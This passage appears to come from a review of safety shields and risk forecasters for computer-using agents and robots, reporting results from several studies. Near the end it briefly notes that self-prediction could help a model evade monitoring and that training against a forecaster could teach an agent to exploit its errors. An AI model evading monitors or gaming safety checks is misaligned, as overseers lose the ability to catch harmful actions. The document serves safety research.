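| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

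Mandatory checks improved safety for all four models, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. The smallest differences may be due to chance, since the Qwen agent's safety score was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs without forecasts.

The household results were worse. Mandatory checks raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two models. The checks also made the models process 6.3 times as much text in the workflows and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks.

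Optional forecasts had little effect, partly because the agents rarely asked for them. The agents requested at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of workflows and in at most 16% of household tasks. In the workflows, they changed their next action about nine times in ten after consulting a forecast, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%.

Zhao and colleagues tested how accurately seven models forecast risks in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in workflows and three in household tasks. Because most actions are harmless, some models had high overall accuracy even though they missed many of the risky ones. Several also detected a much smaller share of later risks than of risks in the next action. This is a problem for methods meant mainly to warn of delayed harm.

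### When the forecast is wrong or meaningless

To answer the third question, Zhao and colleagues damaged the forecasts used in the mandatory checks. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, garbled its key words, or reversed the whole forecast so that safe steps appeared risky and risky ones safe. They also tried replacing the forecast with the action's true result, which they got by running the action in a separate copy of the environment. The table gives some results for the Qwen agent.

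| Forecast | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Whole forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| True result of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Damaged forecasts could thus preserve the safety gain, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gain need not come from using valid predictions. But four of the five kinds of damage didn't change whether the step was marked as risky, so the shield could still block the steps marked as dangerous in the original forecast. These results show that the agent can be safer without a meaningful explanation, but they don't show that it would be safer without a meaningful forecast.

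The explanation seems to matter more for completing tasks. When unrelated text replaced it, the Qwen agent's completion score fell by 10.5 points, presumably because the agent knew that a step was blocked but not why. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. Without SafePred's explanations, the agent still followed the rules in every task but completed only 7.

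Reversing the forecast makes the shield block most of what the agent tries to do, because most steps are harmless and the reversed forecast marks them as unsafe. With Gemini, this gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

The effect also varied between models. For Gemini, removing, replacing or garbling the explanation made the agent less safe and less successful than it was with normal forecasts. Of the three models, only Gemini clearly benefited from seeing the true result of each action, which raised its safety score from 72.2 to 82.4. For Qwen and GLM, the true result was no better than the forecast. An agent that knows exactly what its next action will do can still cause harm that builds up later or that the safety checks do not cover.

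In one household task, a correct warning failed to prevent harm. An agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The shield blocked the step and suggested switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The shield let the agent pour, and the task failed its safety check.

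Optional forecasts were sometimes falsely reassuring. One agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The forecast risk was zero, so the agent filed the report, but the evaluation recorded a violation of the access rules.

A shield can therefore improve safety by identifying dangerous steps, by making the agent reconsider, or simply by reducing how much the agent does. Comparing the shield with one that blocks the same share of steps at random could separate the first effect from the other two. Zhao and colleagues did not include this comparison, but a study of robots did.

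### WAtcher: imagining a robot's next movement

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot policy with two parts. One generates video of what the cameras will show, and the other uses that video to choose the robot's movements. Such policies normally carry out every movement they generate. Before the robot moves, WAtcher holds the proposed movement fixed and uses the policy's video part to predict the result.

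A small network called Safe-Guard then estimates the risk from the current camera views, the robot's position, the proposed commands and the imagined result. In the main tests, a movement consists of 16 commands. Safe-Guard scores each command and the movement as a whole, and uses the highest of these scores, so one dangerous command is enough to reject the movement. After a rejection, the arm moves back towards an earlier position and the policy tries again. In simulation, three rejections in a row stop the robot. The check adds 32 milliseconds to the 92 the policy needs for each decision.

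Safe-Guard learned from about 25,000 examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. To create them, a program altered expert movements, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and recorded any collisions or dropped objects. Almost all of this happened in simulation, and the policy did not change.

Shan and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements accepted. Random guessing scores 50%. These are the results on tasks that Safe-Guard had not trained on:

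| Source of the imagined future | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, current camera views only | 75.6% |
| Policy's general forecast, not specific to the proposed movement | 76.5% |
| Separate world model, for the proposed movement | 78.4% |
| Policy's own video component, for the proposed movement | 81.0% |

Most of the benefit came from predicting the result of the specific movement. Using the policy's own video component added 2.6 points over a separate world model of the same design and avoided running a second model. Prediction helped more with dropped objects than with collisions. The commands often show that the arm will hit something, but whether an object slips is visible only in the result.

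More accurate imagined futures would not remove all the errors. On new scenes from familiar tasks, balanced accuracy was 84.9% without an imagined future, 89.7% with one imagined by the policy, and 93.6% with the true outcome from the simulator.

Shan and colleagues then let the robot act on these judgments, and compared Safe-Guard with random rejections at the same rate. In 80 simulated trials with varied scenes, hazardous events occurred in 27.5% of trials with the policy alone. Random rejection lowered this to 25%, Safe-Guard without the imagined future to 16.3%, and Safe-Guard with it to 10%. Task success rose slightly, from 78.8% to 82.5%. In this case, most of the safety gain depended on which movements the shield rejected, and the imagined future improved those choices.

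On a real robot arm in deliberately hazardous scenes, Safe-Guard reduced the number of runs with a hazard from 43 to 6 out of 60. Without the imagined images, it reduced the number to 13. Success on ordinary tasks was almost unchanged, at 74% with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without it.

Safe-Guard was still wrong about most of the movements it rejected. When Shan and colleagues replayed 208 rejected movements in the simulator, only 47 caused a hazard. Each of the other 161 rejections made the robot retreat for about 1.4 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem for a computer-using agent, which has to find another way to do its task if the shield keeps blocking the obvious one.

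### Can language models predict their own choices?

SafePred and DreamGuard forecast what an action will do. A language model can also be asked to predict which action it will choose. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Me, Myself, and π* without letting the models write out any reasoning, so that they couldn't produce the answer first and then report it.

Naphade and colleagues had models predict a particular word among the first ten of their answers in one task, and which option they would choose after reasoning at length about an ethical dilemma in another. They also asked other models to make the same predictions about each model. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models did. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

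However, the predictions were unreliable, with the models identifying the right word in only 38% to 60% of cases. In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did, so it had some information about what it would choose after reasoning.

This is the closest counterpart in language models to the queries in Introspection Learning. Unlike a solver's proof, a language model's prediction is just another output and can be wrong. The tests also did not cover safety or the consequences of actions. A model might correctly predict that it will delete a folder without recognising that the folder holds the only copy of someone's work. Naphade and colleagues warn that self-prediction could also help a model evade monitoring by avoiding outputs that a monitor would catch.

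### Using the forecasts in training

A brief search found no study that uses safety forecasts to train a language-model agent's own policy by reinforcement learning. Some studies come close. *JANUS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the shield to foresee unsafe outcomes, but does not train the agent it protects. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does train the agent to forecast, by rewarding it when its predicted next state is close to the real one. This is done before the agent trains on its tasks, to improve performance rather than safety. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which a language model's forecasts of experimental results serve as rewards, also to improve performance.

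*SafeDojo* uses predicted collisions to train robot policies. A language-model agent could learn similarly if the trainer subtracted each step's predicted risk from its reward.

But such training could teach the agent to exploit its forecaster's errors, as the Road Runner agent exploited its Blocker's errors. Delayed harm would be an obvious weak point, since several forecasters that Zhao and colleagues tested missed many of the risks beyond the next action.
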